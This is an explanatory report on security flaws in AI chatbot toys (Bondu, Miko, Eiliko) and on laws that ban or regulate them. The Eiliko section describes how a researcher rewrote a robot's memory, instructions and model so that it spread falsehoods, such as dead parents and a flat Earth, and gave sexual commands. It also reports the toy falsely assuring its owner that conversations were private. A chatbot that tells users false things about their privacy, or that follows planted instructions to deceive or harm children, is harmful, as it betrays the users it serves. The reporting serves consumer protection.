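Fairplay's Rachel Franz complained that it was unclear how Amazon would approve toys. Amazon already requires approval for products such as fire extinguishers and life jackets, and Infobae reports that sellers can qualify through liability insurance, outside testing or continuous checks. Insurance might compensate a family, but it would not reveal that a toy panda's guardrails fail after half an hour. One test would not be enough, because a maker can change the model behind a toy after Amazon has approved it. Continuous checks would have to include long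 conversations, pretend play and restarting the toy.

Neither Amazon's rule nor California's ban on sales from 2027 applies to toys that families already own. Fairplay and its allies asked Amazon and eBay to warn these families and offer refunds. Owners of the Alilo bunny can at least stop paying $4.99 a month for its chatbot.

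## Bondu, Miko and Eiliko: toys whose conversations strangers could read or rewrite

No outsider had interfered with the toys that PIRG tested. But chatbot toys send their conversations through servers, and in 2026 researchers found several of these servers open to strangers. Anyone with a Google account could read what children had said to Bondu's soft toys. With Eiliko, a palm-sized robot, an outsider could also rewrite the stored text and settings that shaped its replies. After such a change, a reporter's Eiliko told him that his parents were dead.

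### Bondu: a staff page open to any Google account

The security researcher Joseph Thacker writes in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that a neighbour who had pre-ordered two Bondu toys asked him whether they were safe. His first impression was good because the toys were expensive and the company's website had a section on safety and mentioned two certifications. He asked a friend, Joel, to look at the servers behind the toys' app.

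Joel started on Saturday 10 January. After about half an hour he found the address of a page with a single button, "Login with Google". It looked like a page for parents. He logged in with his own account and arrived in the console that Bondu's staff used to run the service. Thacker tried his account, and it worked too. (Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, evidently a slip, because the toys used GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August.)

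The console showed every conversation that any child had had with a Bondu toy. It also showed:

- the child's name, birth date, likes and dislikes
- the names of family members
- the goals that parents had set for the child
- the name the child had given the toy
- the toy's battery level, whether it was awake, and its rough location

Bondu confirmed that it had exposed more than 50,000 transcripts, according to PhoneArena's *Researchers find that a new children's AI toy might be putting them*. PhoneArena describes the page as a portal for parents, but Thacker says it was the company's main administration panel, which better explains why a single login opened every family's records.

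Google's login confirmed who each visitor was, but Bondu's console then let everyone in without checking whether they worked for the company. Thacker calls this an authentication bypass, although the missing step was authorisation, as it was with DJI's vacuums. He and Joel found the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the service, where anyone who guessed a child's ID could retrieve that child's profile.

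Bondu kept each child's profile and conversations so that the toy could refer back to them. Its server gave these records to the language model before each reply. Parents who wanted a toy that remembered their child therefore had to let the company store this information. As far as Thacker could tell, the privacy policy disclosed the storage, but he doubts many people read it.

Joel emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 pm and contacted the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. He sent the full report at 6:44 pm, and the company took the console offline at 6:54. Strangers could still get in for more than two hours after the first email, though some accounts of the case mention only the ten minutes Bondu took to act once the right person had the details. The lead engineer worked until six in the morning, and by the next day Bondu had fixed both flaws and others. It also began setting up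 a programme to reward researchers who report flaws.

Bondu checked the console's access records and told the researchers that nobody else had got in without permission. This is better evidence than most makers offer, but it covers only the console. Someone who guessed children's ID numbers would not have needed it, and Thacker doesn't say whether the company checked for this.

It is less clear whether an outsider could have taken over a Bondu toy. The console had controls for restarting toys and updating their firmware, but the researchers did not report using them. Thacker praises Bondu for offering no way to listen live through the microphone or change the toy's replies during a conversation, and for deleting sound recordings after a set period. An intruder who could install altered firmware might have been able to listen live or change replies anyway. But the console may have sent out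 only Bondu's own updates, so that an intruder could do little more than restart the toys.

Bondu's employees could still see the conversations after the console was closed to strangers, because the whole team shared the work of customer support. Thacker points out that criminals often trick or bribe support staff, as they have done at mobile phone companies to steal customers' numbers. Before this, he would have considered buying a Bondu for his own children.

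### Miko: the toy's half of the conversation

The next month, American senators said that Miko, which makes the Miko 3 and Miko Mini robots, had exposed audio files of its toys' replies.

A toy's replies don't include the child's voice, but they can reveal what the child said because chatbots tend to repeat it. A hypothetical reply such as "Happy sixth birthday, Emma! I'm sorry Grandpa is in hospital" would reveal the child's name and age and her grandfather's hospital stay.

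PIRG later praised Miko's guardrails, but a parent can't judge from a toy's good behaviour how well the company protects its server.

### Eiliko's replies came from Beijing

The Chinese company Energize Lab launched Eilik, a small desktop robot, in 2023. Its smaller successor, Eiliko, clips onto a bag and reacts to touch, voice and the owner's mood, according to Notebookcheck's *Eiliko*. Energize Lab raised money for it through advance orders on Kickstarter. The robots are popular in the United States and Japan, and sell for around $140 on Amazon.

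Sammy Azdoufal, who had found the flaw in DJI's vacuums in February, bought an Eiliko in a Japanese electronics shop that summer. He then reverse-engineered its app. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* summarises the technical report he published.

The robot sends its owner's speech to servers in Beijing, where Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, generates the replies.

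An outsider therefore did not need access to the robot or its Wi-Fi network. The app's addresses for Energize Lab's servers all used unencrypted connections, which exposed conversations to others on the same network. Worse, some of the servers, including ones that held the robots' settings, did not check who was contacting them.

| What an outsider could change | What it does in a normal conversation |
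|---|---|
| Memory | Supplies facts about the owner, such as a name or a relative |
| Instructions | Set the robot's personality and manner of speaking |
| Language model | Composes the reply |
| Voice | Turns the reply into sound |

A false memory leaves the model working normally but gives it a wrong fact, so everything it says about that fact will be wrong. New instructions change how the robot talks about everything. If the outsider substitutes another model, Qwen's safety training no longer applies. The new model would presumably also receive what the owner says, so an outsider who ran it could follow the conversation as it happened.

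Azdoufal tested such changes on robots speaking English and French, with natural-sounding replacement voices. He said owners would see no sign that a different AI system was answering.

### The test on a reporter's toy

Sean Hollister, a journalist at The Verge, bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. He asked whether the robot ever told anyone else what he said to it, and LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) opens with that question. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes in detail what happened after the conversation.

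"Your secrets are safe with me," the robot replied. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the complete transcript.

For a child, the robot's answer has the same effect as a lie, but the robot did not lie in the way a person would. A language model has no information about who can open the database that stores its replies unless somebody supplies it. The robot generated what a friend would be likely to say. Azdoufal got nearly the same answer from his own robot, along with "Friends keep secrets forever!" A maker could prevent this particular falsehood by instructing the model to say that the company stores conversations.

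The transcript also shows that Azdoufal had current data, not just an old copy, because Hollister was a new customer and his words reached the open database almost immediately.

Azdoufal then changed the robot's memory and the way its model responded. The robot called Hollister "Martha" and claimed that his parents had died in a car accident. A Russian article, *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026), reports that the robot telephoned its owner with this news. This is probably a misreading of the English word "called", since the other accounts only describe the robot speaking.

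The robot also insisted that the Earth was flat. When Hollister objected that a teacher had said otherwise, it answered, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat, I verified it myself," and urged him to believe it instead. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter helped people resist group pressure. If a dissenting adult can protect a child in the same way, a toy that contradicts the adult could weaken that protection. Azdoufal also planted a made-up prejudice. The robot advised Hollister to stay away from people with green hair, according to the French technology site Clubic.

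Some guardrails still worked. When asked about getting into a stranger's car, the robot warned against it. When asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about that topic, which avoids a false claim but would not reassure a worried parent.

These answers are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. Azdoufal had supplied text about the shape of the Earth, and the model followed it, but none of the accounts say he tried to make the robot recommend getting into strangers' cars. The model may have warned against doing so because of its ordinary training, since nothing in the altered text contradicted the warning.

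In a later test, Azdoufal asked Hollister to reconnect the robot to the internet, and it then gave sexually explicit, coercive commands. The accounts don't say whether Azdoufal replaced the model, which would have removed its guardrails entirely, or wrote stronger instructions for the existing one. For a parent, the method matters less than the fact that a stranger could make the toy say such things, even though it had earlier refused to endorse getting into a stranger's car.

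Hollister knew about the experiment in advance, so the test shows what a stranger could make the robot say, but not how a child or an unsuspecting adult would react. Hollister has children and decided not to let the robot near them. According to Clubic, he meant to throw it away.

### What Energize Lab had stored

Besides the transcripts, the data included profiles of households, which the service built by analysing conversations each night. The profiles covered 24 categories of information, including names, ages, birthdays, addresses, occupations, relatives, pets and personality traits. One described a 52-year-old customer service worker as kind and hardworking, and as someone who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated".

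She may never have told the robot that she was isolated. The profile could be inferred from many small remarks and could be wrong, but it would be useful to a fraudster either way. Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026), a Hungarian report on the case, warns that an attacker can learn from such a profile which subjects would help to win someone's trust.

A stranger who can both read the woman's profile and edit her robot is more dangerous than one who can do only one or the other, because they can approach her through something she already talks to at home. The robot could mention a new friend or an investment, in a tone chosen to suit a lonely person. Nobody has reported such a fraud, but Azdoufal had both kinds of access to Hollister's robot.

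Azdoufal also searched the database for "suicide" and got back passages in which users had asked about death. An attacker could look for the most vulnerable owners in the same way, without reading millions of conversations.

The company also kept some photographs of children and short sound recordings at web addresses anyone could open. The photographs were linked to a larger robot in the same family, which has a camera. Most of the recordings were unintelligible, but some held brief commands to the robots, and a longer one had a baby crying in the background. According to Clubic, Energize Lab's privacy policy said that it would delete sound as soon as its partners had processed it, which would mean the company should not have kept these recordings, even securely.

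### Thirteen million conversations or 8.3 million

Accounts of the case differ on the numbers, nearly all of which come from Azdoufal. The Verge reported 13 million conversations, while Cybernews reported about 8.3 million, stored as readable text in one Alibaba database in Beijing. The larger figure may include other databases or come from a later count, or the two counts may use different definitions of a conversation.

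Divided among 68,000 robots, 13 million conversations is about 190 each. If the system counts each question and its answer as a conversation, that is roughly an hour and a half of talk per robot, at two exchanges a minute. If it counts whole chats, that is one a day for six months. The lower total gives about 120 per robot. Either total is large enough to raise privacy concerns. How the system counts conversations matters mainly because headlines make the figure sound like 13 million separate talks with children.

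The counts of robots fit together better. Azdoufal obtained some of them from Energize Lab's internal data.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 171,000 | Robots that Energize Lab has made |
| About 74,500 | Robots registered to a user account |
| 61,500 to 68,000 | Robots that had connected to the servers in the past year |
| 103,956 | Internet addresses linked to the Eiliko line |

The 68,000 in most reports is therefore the upper limit on the number of robots in use. More than half of the robots ever made had no registered owner. Some may have been in warehouses, and others may belong to people who use them without an account.

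The 103,956 internet addresses that Cybernews calls "household" addresses can't each represent a separate household using a registered robot, because only about 74,500 robots were registered. Internet providers often change a home's address, and a robot that hangs from a bag may connect in several places, so one would expect an average of one and a half addresses per active robot.

The number of children is less clear. TechSpot reports that the United States was the largest source of the data, then mentions more than 31,000 children's profiles without making clear whether that figure covers only the United States or all the data. Clubic and Origo give 31,000 as the number of children in the United States alone. The Russian article says the 31,000 were almost half of all profiles, which it may have calculated by dividing 31,000 by the 68,000 robots. Cybernews reports almost 32,000 profiles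 related to children and names no country.

The figures of 31,000 and 32,000 are probably versions of one worldwide count, though they may come from different databases. If 31,000 were the American figure and 32,000 the worldwide one, nearly all the children would live in the United States, which is unlikely for a robot that also sells well in Japan. A profile "related to" children could also belong to a parent who talked about a son or daughter, so the worldwide figure may overstate how many children used the robot.

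### One altered toy and 68,000 others

Azdoufal said that an attacker could change every active robot at once, and TechSpot's headline presents this as fact, describing the whole fleet as "open to a remote takeover". The public evidence shows only that he altered Hollister's robot and tested changes on robots in two languages, apparently with the owners' consent.

The claim is still plausible. The robots depended on the same servers, and the servers that accepted changes to a robot's settings did so without verifying who sent them. An attacker might not need a single command that reaches every robot. A program that edited one robot per second, a rate chosen only for illustration, would get through 68,000 in about 19 hours.

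Several things could have slowed or stopped the attack. The attacker would have needed a way to list the robots, which access to the databases probably provided. The server might have limited the number of changes from one source, or an engineer might have noticed the traffic. The attacker would also have had to pay for each reply after switching the robots to a different language model, although Energize Lab would have kept paying if the attacker had only edited the instructions.

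Azdoufal could not have proved the claim without tampering with strangers' toys, some of them in children's bedrooms. A fair test would use a copy of the system with no real customers, which only the company could provide. The public catalogue of flaws supports part of what he said. It lists the missing check for changing the model and rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10, based on how serious it is and how easily an outsider can use it. The rating doesn't mean that anyone has tried it on a whole fleet.

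Attackers could also tamper with the robots through software updates. Azdoufal found that intruders had already broken into a server that Energize Lab shared with two Pakistani organisations, one of them a college in Rawalpindi. The intruders had installed malicious software through the college's website in March 2026. He said they were "one permission check away from replacing the firmware". The risk was greater because the robots downloaded updates without verifying them, which was one of the catalogued flaws.

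An attacker who controlled the firmware would have controlled the machines as well as the settings on the server. Azdoufal found no evidence that the intruders had replaced any firmware, and they may not have known that the server had anything to do with toys. But their break-in means that Energize Lab's security had already failed against somebody with worse intentions than a researcher.

### Silence, then an apology

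Azdoufal wrote to Energize Lab first and gave it 72 hours. That is very little time to repair dozens of flaws, but it is enough to reply or to take a server offline, as Bondu had done. Nothing appeared in public until long after the deadline.

Hollister then spent more than a month trying to reach the company. He wrote to ten addresses, including those of the founder, the press office and customer support, and contacted employees on LinkedIn. According to Clubic, he received only an automatic message and a vague promise to inform the technical team. At least one person at the company therefore knew that a journalist was asking about security.

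The story came out on 15 October, and nine entries in the public catalogue of flaws appeared the same day. Four were critical, and the worst scored 9.9 out of 10. One entry concerned a default administrator password that the company had never changed. Many of its other administrator passwords were on published lists of common passwords that attackers try first. At that point, 42 of the 44 problems that Azdoufal could check remotely were still unfixed.

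Publishing the reports while so many flaws were unfixed risked helping attackers. But owners couldn't protect themselves until they knew about the flaws, and private warnings had achieved almost nothing. Changing a password would not have helped owners, because the fault was in the servers. Azdoufal advised them to tell the robots nothing sensitive and to consider switching off the online chat.

Energize Lab eventually admitted the basic security problems and apologised, as Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta* reports. Clubic still described near-silence on 19 October, so the apology presumably came after that. The company said that it had done three things:

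- closed off access from outside
- disabled the interface through which outsiders could change the robots' replies
- suspended the robots' long-term memory

If the company did all this properly, strangers could no longer read the conversations or edit the replies, which were the two worst dangers. Suspending the memory would also stop the robots from using false facts that somebody had already planted. Owners lose a feature they paid for, but the suspension is sensible while the company works out which memories are genuine.

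Türkiye Gazetesi's only source for these repairs is the company, and no account includes an independent test. Ecovacs and DJI both announced fixes before they were complete, so a company's claim is weak evidence. Azdoufal is well placed to check the repairs because he has a list of 44 problems and knows how each one behaved. He could repeat the test in an afternoon on a robot whose owner consents.

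The three measures also don't cover the unverified updates, the unencrypted connections or the intruders on the shared server. In Türkiye Gazetesi's account, the company didn't say whether it had deleted the stored profiles, or whether its records showed that anyone besides Azdoufal had opened them. Bondu answered that last question within days, at least for its console. A repair can't recover conversations that someone has already copied. Turkish online shops were still offering both Eilik and Eiliko.

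### Why the owner might blame the toy

An intruder who alters an Eiliko's settings can change the opinions it expresses while leaving its face and voice the same. It may still have the owner's birthday and the dog's name in its memory. People would attribute such a change of opinion in a person or an animal to a mind.

*Enabot Ebo Air smart robot hacking flaw found, and fixed*, from the British consumer group Which?, describes an older flaw in a small wheeled home robot. An attacker could drive it, film with it and speak through it, again without the owner knowing. An owner might at least notice the robot moving by itself, but the only sign that a chatbot has been rewritten is what it says.

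The flat-Earth exchange is especially misleading because the robot sounded like a person with a firm conviction. It held to its claim under questioning, said it had checked the matter itself, and dismissed the teacher. These responses came from planted text, which the server supplied again for each reply. A language model's ordinary mistakes tend to vary from one answer to the next, but a planted falsehood comes back every time, so a takeover can look more like a settled belief than a malfunction does.

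Consistency doesn't prove a takeover, however. The GoLabs panda that PIRG tested also had a long-term memory, and such a memory could store an older sibling's joke without any outsider being involved. A frightening reply isn't good evidence either. IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'* reports that in a BBC test, a plush toy called My Baby Bunny answered a question about the word "sexual" with "I can't help with killing you". Its safety system had apparently misclassified the conversation as a crisis.

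Such faults make a rare takeover hard to recognise. Suppose that in one month 1% of 68,000 robots, or 680, say something alarming because of ordinary faults, and a stranger alters 20 others to do the same. If every family that hears something alarming assumes a fault, about 97% will be right, but the 20 families with hacked robots will be wrong. These numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever faults are much more common than attacks.

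An attack on the whole fleet would be easier to spot than a stranger altering one child's toy, because thousands of owners would hear the same strange claims in the same week and could compare them online.

Makers also teach customers to expect a robot to have a will of its own. Panasonic has sold more than 10,000 of its Nicobo, a round robot covered in knitted fabric that answers or stays silent depending on its "mood". It speaks a kind of baby talk, so owners have to guess what it wants. In *The Nicobo Robot Companion*, the project's leader, Masuda Yōichirō, explains that a device that always reacts the same way would not seem lifelike. The design is harmless and apparently much loved by owners, about 150 of whom travelled at their own expense to a gathering at the factory. But owners who enjoy unpredictable behaviour have less reason to be suspicious of it.

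In a press release for Éloi, a robot it had not yet delivered, Animotion Robotics (2026) promised an "independent soul" that decides for itself what it wishes to do. The company also claimed that Éloi has its own temperament and can feel lonely. These sales claims are not evidence that the robot wishes or feels anything. An owner who believed them would probably see a sudden change in the robot's character as personal growth, even though a stranger might have caused it.

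An owner cannot reliably find out whether a robot has been compromised by asking it. Eiliko said its conversations were private while strangers could read the transcripts, and an intruder who controls a robot's instructions can make it deny any tampering. Owners need a record from outside the conversation. A maker's app could show what the robot has stored about the family, which model and instructions it is using, and when each of these last changed. If an owner found "parents died in a car accident" in that list, added at three in the morning, they would know that somebody had put it there.

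## California's ban on chatbot toys and the security rules for connected products

Owners of an Eiliko could not secure the open servers that let a stranger rewrite its memory, so protection had to come from the company or the law. On 10 September 2026, five weeks before the Eiliko story came out, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 867, which bans toys with companion chatbots until 2031. The ban applies even to toys whose servers are secure. The European Union and Britain have instead set security rules for most connected products. American privacy law restricts what companies do with children's data.

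### What SB 867 prohibits

The ban itself is one sentence long. In the official text, which a bill tracker reproduces in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), nobody may make, sell or exchange a toy that includes a companion chatbot, possess one with intent to sell it, or offer one to a shop. The reach of that sentence depends on two definitions:

- A toy is a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16".
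- A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

The law exempts customer service bots. It also exempts video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex. Stand-alone voice assistants are exempt if they don't sustain a relationship and are unlikely to provoke emotional responses.

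The first draft of the ban covered toys for children aged 12 or younger (California Senate, 2025). Legislators later raised the limit to cover everyone under 18. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) shows that they then lowered it to 16. They also added the word "marketed", so that a maker's stated intention no longer decides what counts as a toy. According to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), only one Assembly member and no senators voted against the final version.

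The text gives no start date, but under California's constitution an ordinary law takes effect on 1 January of the following year. The ban therefore runs from 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031. Families may keep toys they already own, whereas Germany's ban on Cayla also covered possession.

No agency is responsible for enforcing the ban. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an analysis from June, explains that a person injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. A family therefore doesn't have to prove how much money it lost, but it must show some injury. A family that likes its illegal toy has little reason to sue, and a family whose child's transcripts were secretly copied by a stranger may not know that it can. Collecting money from a small company in Shenzhen would also be difficult,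 so it would be much easier to sue the shop that sold the toy.

### The case for a pause and the objections

SB 867 "hits the pause button" while legislators work out proper protections, according to the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote the bill. Padilla compared it with existing limits on toxic substances and choking hazards. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch told the committee that children learn social skills from people and imaginative play, and that these toys simulate attachment. Children Now, the advocacy group sponsoring the bill, also argued on security grounds in *SB 867* (2026) that one flaw could reach millions of children and that updates can change a toy after a parent has bought it. Bondu's staff page and Eiliko's servers are smaller-scale examples of what the group feared.

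The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, objected that the ban treats a toy with filters and parental controls the same as one without. Its *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that makers then have no reason to compete on safety. There is some support for this, since FoloToy and Miko both improved their toys after PIRG's tests and now face the same ban as the GoLabs panda. Still, as with Amazon's removals, a pause is easier to defend while there is no agreed safety test.

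Reason also predicted that the law would cover tutoring tools and other learning platforms. That objection was stronger against the earlier version, which covered anyone under 18. The final law covers only physical products for play, although an educational robot could still fall under it. Reason's complaint that foreign makers will carry on regardless is partly right. They can't lawfully sell the toys in California either, but unlike a factory in California, they can still make them for other markets.

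Businesses worried about lawsuits. The Civil Justice Association of California called the definition of a toy too vague, and the California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they knew that a toy broke the law. Legislators did not add that condition. This is hard on shops that unknowingly sell an illegal toy, but it gives shops a reason to ask suppliers what is inside their toys.

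Ed Howard, a lawyer at the Children's Advocacy Institute in San Diego, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* that many good laws "simply haven't been enforced yet". He was talking about earlier laws, but a ban that relies on private lawsuits could easily go unenforced too.

### New York's ban and the calls for more

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys on 24 November. She cited a test in which a researcher told a Miko 3 robot that they liked jumping off high things, and it suggested a window or a roof. The law starts on 22 February 2027 and covers toys for children aged 12 and under, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*. The state's attorney general can seek a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. That is a stronger threat than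 California's, but FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot toys in New York* reported that it was unclear whether officials would inspect shops.

In December the consumer group Public Citizen urged other states to follow and offered them a model bill, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). WXXI News' *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania was already considering a moratorium. A Maryland bill to regulate the toys had failed, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. The Toy Association, the American industry's trade group, opposes moratoriums and wants more study. It has also developed safety guidelines for makers of AI toys, according to ConsumerAffairs. Its earlier update, *AI in Toys*, described them as voluntary.

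Congress has two main proposals, and neither had become law by early December. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, introduced a national ban in April. It would cover imports and childcare articles as well as toys, according to his office's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Ban AI Chatbots in Children's Toys*, the ban would start 180 days after enactment, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission could order recalls. California's law does not provide for recalls. A much milder Senate proposal, a substitute text for the *Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act of 2026* (2026), would require a study and a joint plan from the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

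### What a seller could keep on the market

| Product | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Plush bear for four-year-olds with a chatbot that remembers them | Banned | Banned |
| Robot for 14-year-olds with the same chatbot | Banned | Allowed |
| Robot designed for adults and sold only to them | Allowed | Allowed |
| Doll that plays a recorded phrase when a child presses a button | Allowed | Allowed |
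| Plush bear with a chatbot that forgets each conversation | Arguable | Arguable |

Labeling a chatbot toy for older users doesn't by itself exempt it from California's ban. A seller who prints "16+" on a teddy bear but advertises it with a picture of a toddler has marketed it to children, and Fairplay found similar listings on Amazon. Giella quotes Fairplay's Rachel Franz as saying that even after Amazon's removals, "a few AI toys have slipped through the cracks".

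The ban is harder to apply to a robot that many adults buy. Eiliko's servers held more than 31,000 profiles that apparently related to children, but California's definition depends on how a company designs and markets a product, not on who uses it. If Energize Lab advertised only to adults, it could probably keep selling the robot. The robot might still fall under SB 1119, another law that Newsom signed the same day. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, SB 1119 requires companies to get independent child safety audits if minors can use their companion chatbots.

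A seller is safer calling a toy "scripted" if it really plays fixed lines. But according to the Assembly committee, Hello Barbie chose among thousands of recorded lines and could bring up details from conversations weeks earlier. Although the committee considered it far less dangerous than today's toys, the law doesn't mention language models, so a new doll of that kind could count as adaptive and able to sustain a relationship.

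A maker could also remove the toy's memory, but whether that would make the toy legal depends on the meaning of "including" in the definition. If the word only introduces examples, a bear without memory can still meet a child's social needs and remains illegal. A maker would argue that a lasting relationship is an essential part of the definition. Removing the memory would make the toy less clingy and might reduce the data at risk if the maker really deleted the conversations, but the bear could still explain how to light a match.

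The law also bans toys that "include" a chatbot but doesn't address chatbots added after the sale. A company could sell a robot without a chatbot and offer one as a download the next day. A court might apply the ban anyway if the advertising promised the chatbot.

### What a ban leaves insecure

SB 867 would have kept Bondu's toys out of California shops even after the company fixed its servers. It probably would not have covered Cayla, which used prepared small talk and passages from Wikipedia. It would not have covered CloudPets, which only passed on messages from people, or robot vacuums, which are not toys.

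A ban reduces one security risk, because strangers can't read conversations with toys that were never sold. But toys that families bought before 2027 will still depend on the makers' servers. A company that has lost sales in two large states may also have less money for repairs, and SB 867 doesn't require it to keep old toys safe.

Security rules have the opposite gap. They can require a maker to secure its server, but a toy bear can still talk about sex even if its server is secure.

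| Rule | Starts to apply | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| British product security rules | 29 April 2024 | Office for Product Safety and Standards |
| EU radio equipment security rules | 1 August 2025 | National market authorities |
| Amended US children's privacy rule | 22 April 2026 for most new duties | FTC and state attorneys general |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 | National market authorities |
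| SB 867 | 1 January 2027 | People whom a violation injures |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, design and update duties | 11 December 2027 | National market authorities |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | 1 August 2030 | National market authorities, with customs checks |

### Europe's three laws

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive originally dealt with matters such as interference and electrical safety. A 2022 regulation activated its security requirements, which the European Commission later postponed by a year, to August 2025. Connected devices must not harm the network, and those that handle personal data must protect it. Toys must protect personal data even if their only connection is to a phone by Bluetooth.

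A maker can usually follow a European standard and declare its own product compliant. The Commission doesn't allow this for a product that lets the user go without a password where the standard calls for one, or for a toy whose access controls don't give parents control. An outside body must assess these products.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, goes much further. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must protect products against unauthorised access and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. The act also covers a cloud server if the maker is responsible for the server's software and the product needs the server for any of its functions. Internet-connected toys that talk, film or track location belong to a stricter class, and their makers must either apply recognised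 standards in full or get an outside assessment. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The new Toy Safety Regulation requires makers to assess a toy's dangers before sale, including the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health. Each toy will need a digital product passport, an electronic record of its compliance that customs officers can check. The regulation entered into force in January 2026, but makers have until August 2030 to comply.

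### Britain's three duties

British law requires less but took effect sooner. Makers of connected consumer products must give each product a unique password or let the user choose one. They must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when people who report them will get a reply. They must also state how long they will provide security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

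The rules clearly cover passwords for the product itself, but it is less clear whether they cover Hookii's default administrator password, which was for the company's server. However, a maker that sells in Britain can't simply turn researchers away the way Hypershell did.

### American privacy law and the Apitor case

The main federal law protecting children's data in the United States is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). It covers online services aimed at children under 13, including those that connected toys use, and other services that know a user is under 13. A company must tell parents what it collects and get their consent.

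The FTC amended the rule in 2025. Companies now need a written security programme and a written policy on how long they keep data, and may not keep it indefinitely. They need a parent's separate consent before giving a child's data to others, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The FTC does not consider AI training necessary for a service to work. A toy that sends a child's question to an outside language model for an answer could therefore fall within the exception, but the model's developer could not train on the question without that consent.

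A case against Apitor, a toy maker based in Shenzhen, China, shows that the FTC's powers extend to foreign companies. Apitor sells robot kits that children aged six to 14 build and program. Its Android app required users to share their location and contained another company's software, which collected children's precise locations without their parents' knowledge or consent. This happened without a hack, because Apitor had put the other company's software in its own app, perhaps without paying much attention to what that software did.

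The Justice Department sued on the FTC's behalf in September 2025, and Apitor settled. The company had to delete the data, tell parents what it collects and make sure outside software in its products follows the rule. The settlement also set a $500,000 penalty but suspended it because Apitor could not pay. The case is encouraging for parents because it changed a foreign maker's conduct, but it is a weak deterrent. It also doesn't show what the FTC could do about a foreign company that ignores the agency.

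### An unprotected radio link

Anyone selling a new Cayla in the EU today would have to protect its Bluetooth link under the radio equipment rules. The rules apply to each unit a company puts on the market, so an old design is not exempt. If the maker is outside the EU, EU law requires a business in the EU, such as an importer or authorised representative, to answer for the toy's compliance. National authorities can order shops to withdraw the toy or that business to recall it, without having to win a case in Hong Kong or Los Angeles.

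British law would do little in these cases. Its password rule excludes Bluetooth pairing codes and encryption keys, so it wouldn't cover Cayla's missing code or the keys that Unitree and Ecovacs put in many robots. A doll that can connect to only one device at a time may not count as a connectable product under the law. The requirement to publish a contact for reporting security problems might have helped Context, which spent months trying to reach Spiral Toys about CloudPets.

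California has had a separate security law for connected devices since 2020. It requires "reasonable" security features and covers devices with a Bluetooth address, so the state's attorney general could probably have used it against a doll like Cayla, but parents can't sue under it. New York signed a law in October 2026 to improve the security of connected baby monitors, according to Holt (2026), in *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*, but talking toys are a different product.

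The largest remaining gap is dolls that families bought before these rules took effect. The new European rules don't require makers to add a pairing button to dolls they have already sold.

### A server that doesn't check authorisation

The radio equipment rules apply to the device, so they are poorly suited to the servers of Bondu, DJI and Eiliko. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to control access to such servers. Until then, the EU's general data protection law covers much of the gap, because it requires appropriate security for personal data and applies to foreign companies that offer products to people in the EU. Britain's similar data protection law is more useful here than its product security rules.

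The reporting duty under the Cyber Resilience Act began a month before the Eiliko story came out, and it covers products already in people's homes. A maker that learns of a flaw attackers are using must send a first warning within 24 hours. Bondu's open page alone would not have triggered the duty, because a researcher who finds and reports a flaw is not an attacker. The duty also covers incidents that could put malicious software into a product, so if Energize Lab sold robots in the EU, it may have had to report the break-in on its shared server once it knew about it.

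In the United States, the FTC could act under COPPA, as it did after the breach at Hong Kong-based VTech, which paid $650,000 in 2018. Energize Lab's nightly analysis recorded owners' ages, so the company would find it hard to deny knowing that some were children, even if it argued that Eiliko is a gadget for all ages.

COPPA would not help the 52-year-old woman whose Eiliko profile described her as isolated, because it covers only children under 13. Most of these rules also depend on someone discovering the flaw, and Bondu's console would have looked normal to a parent or a customs officer.

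### A guardrail that weakens

The GoLabs panda drifted into sexual conversation without anyone gaining unauthorised access, so the security rules offer almost no remedy. The Toy Safety Regulation's mental health assessment fits this failure best but is years away. In the meantime, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation can cover risks that the toy rules leave out, and it requires companies to consider a product's learning functions. An authority could use this regulation against the panda's importer, but it doesn't specify how many minutes of conversation a maker must test.

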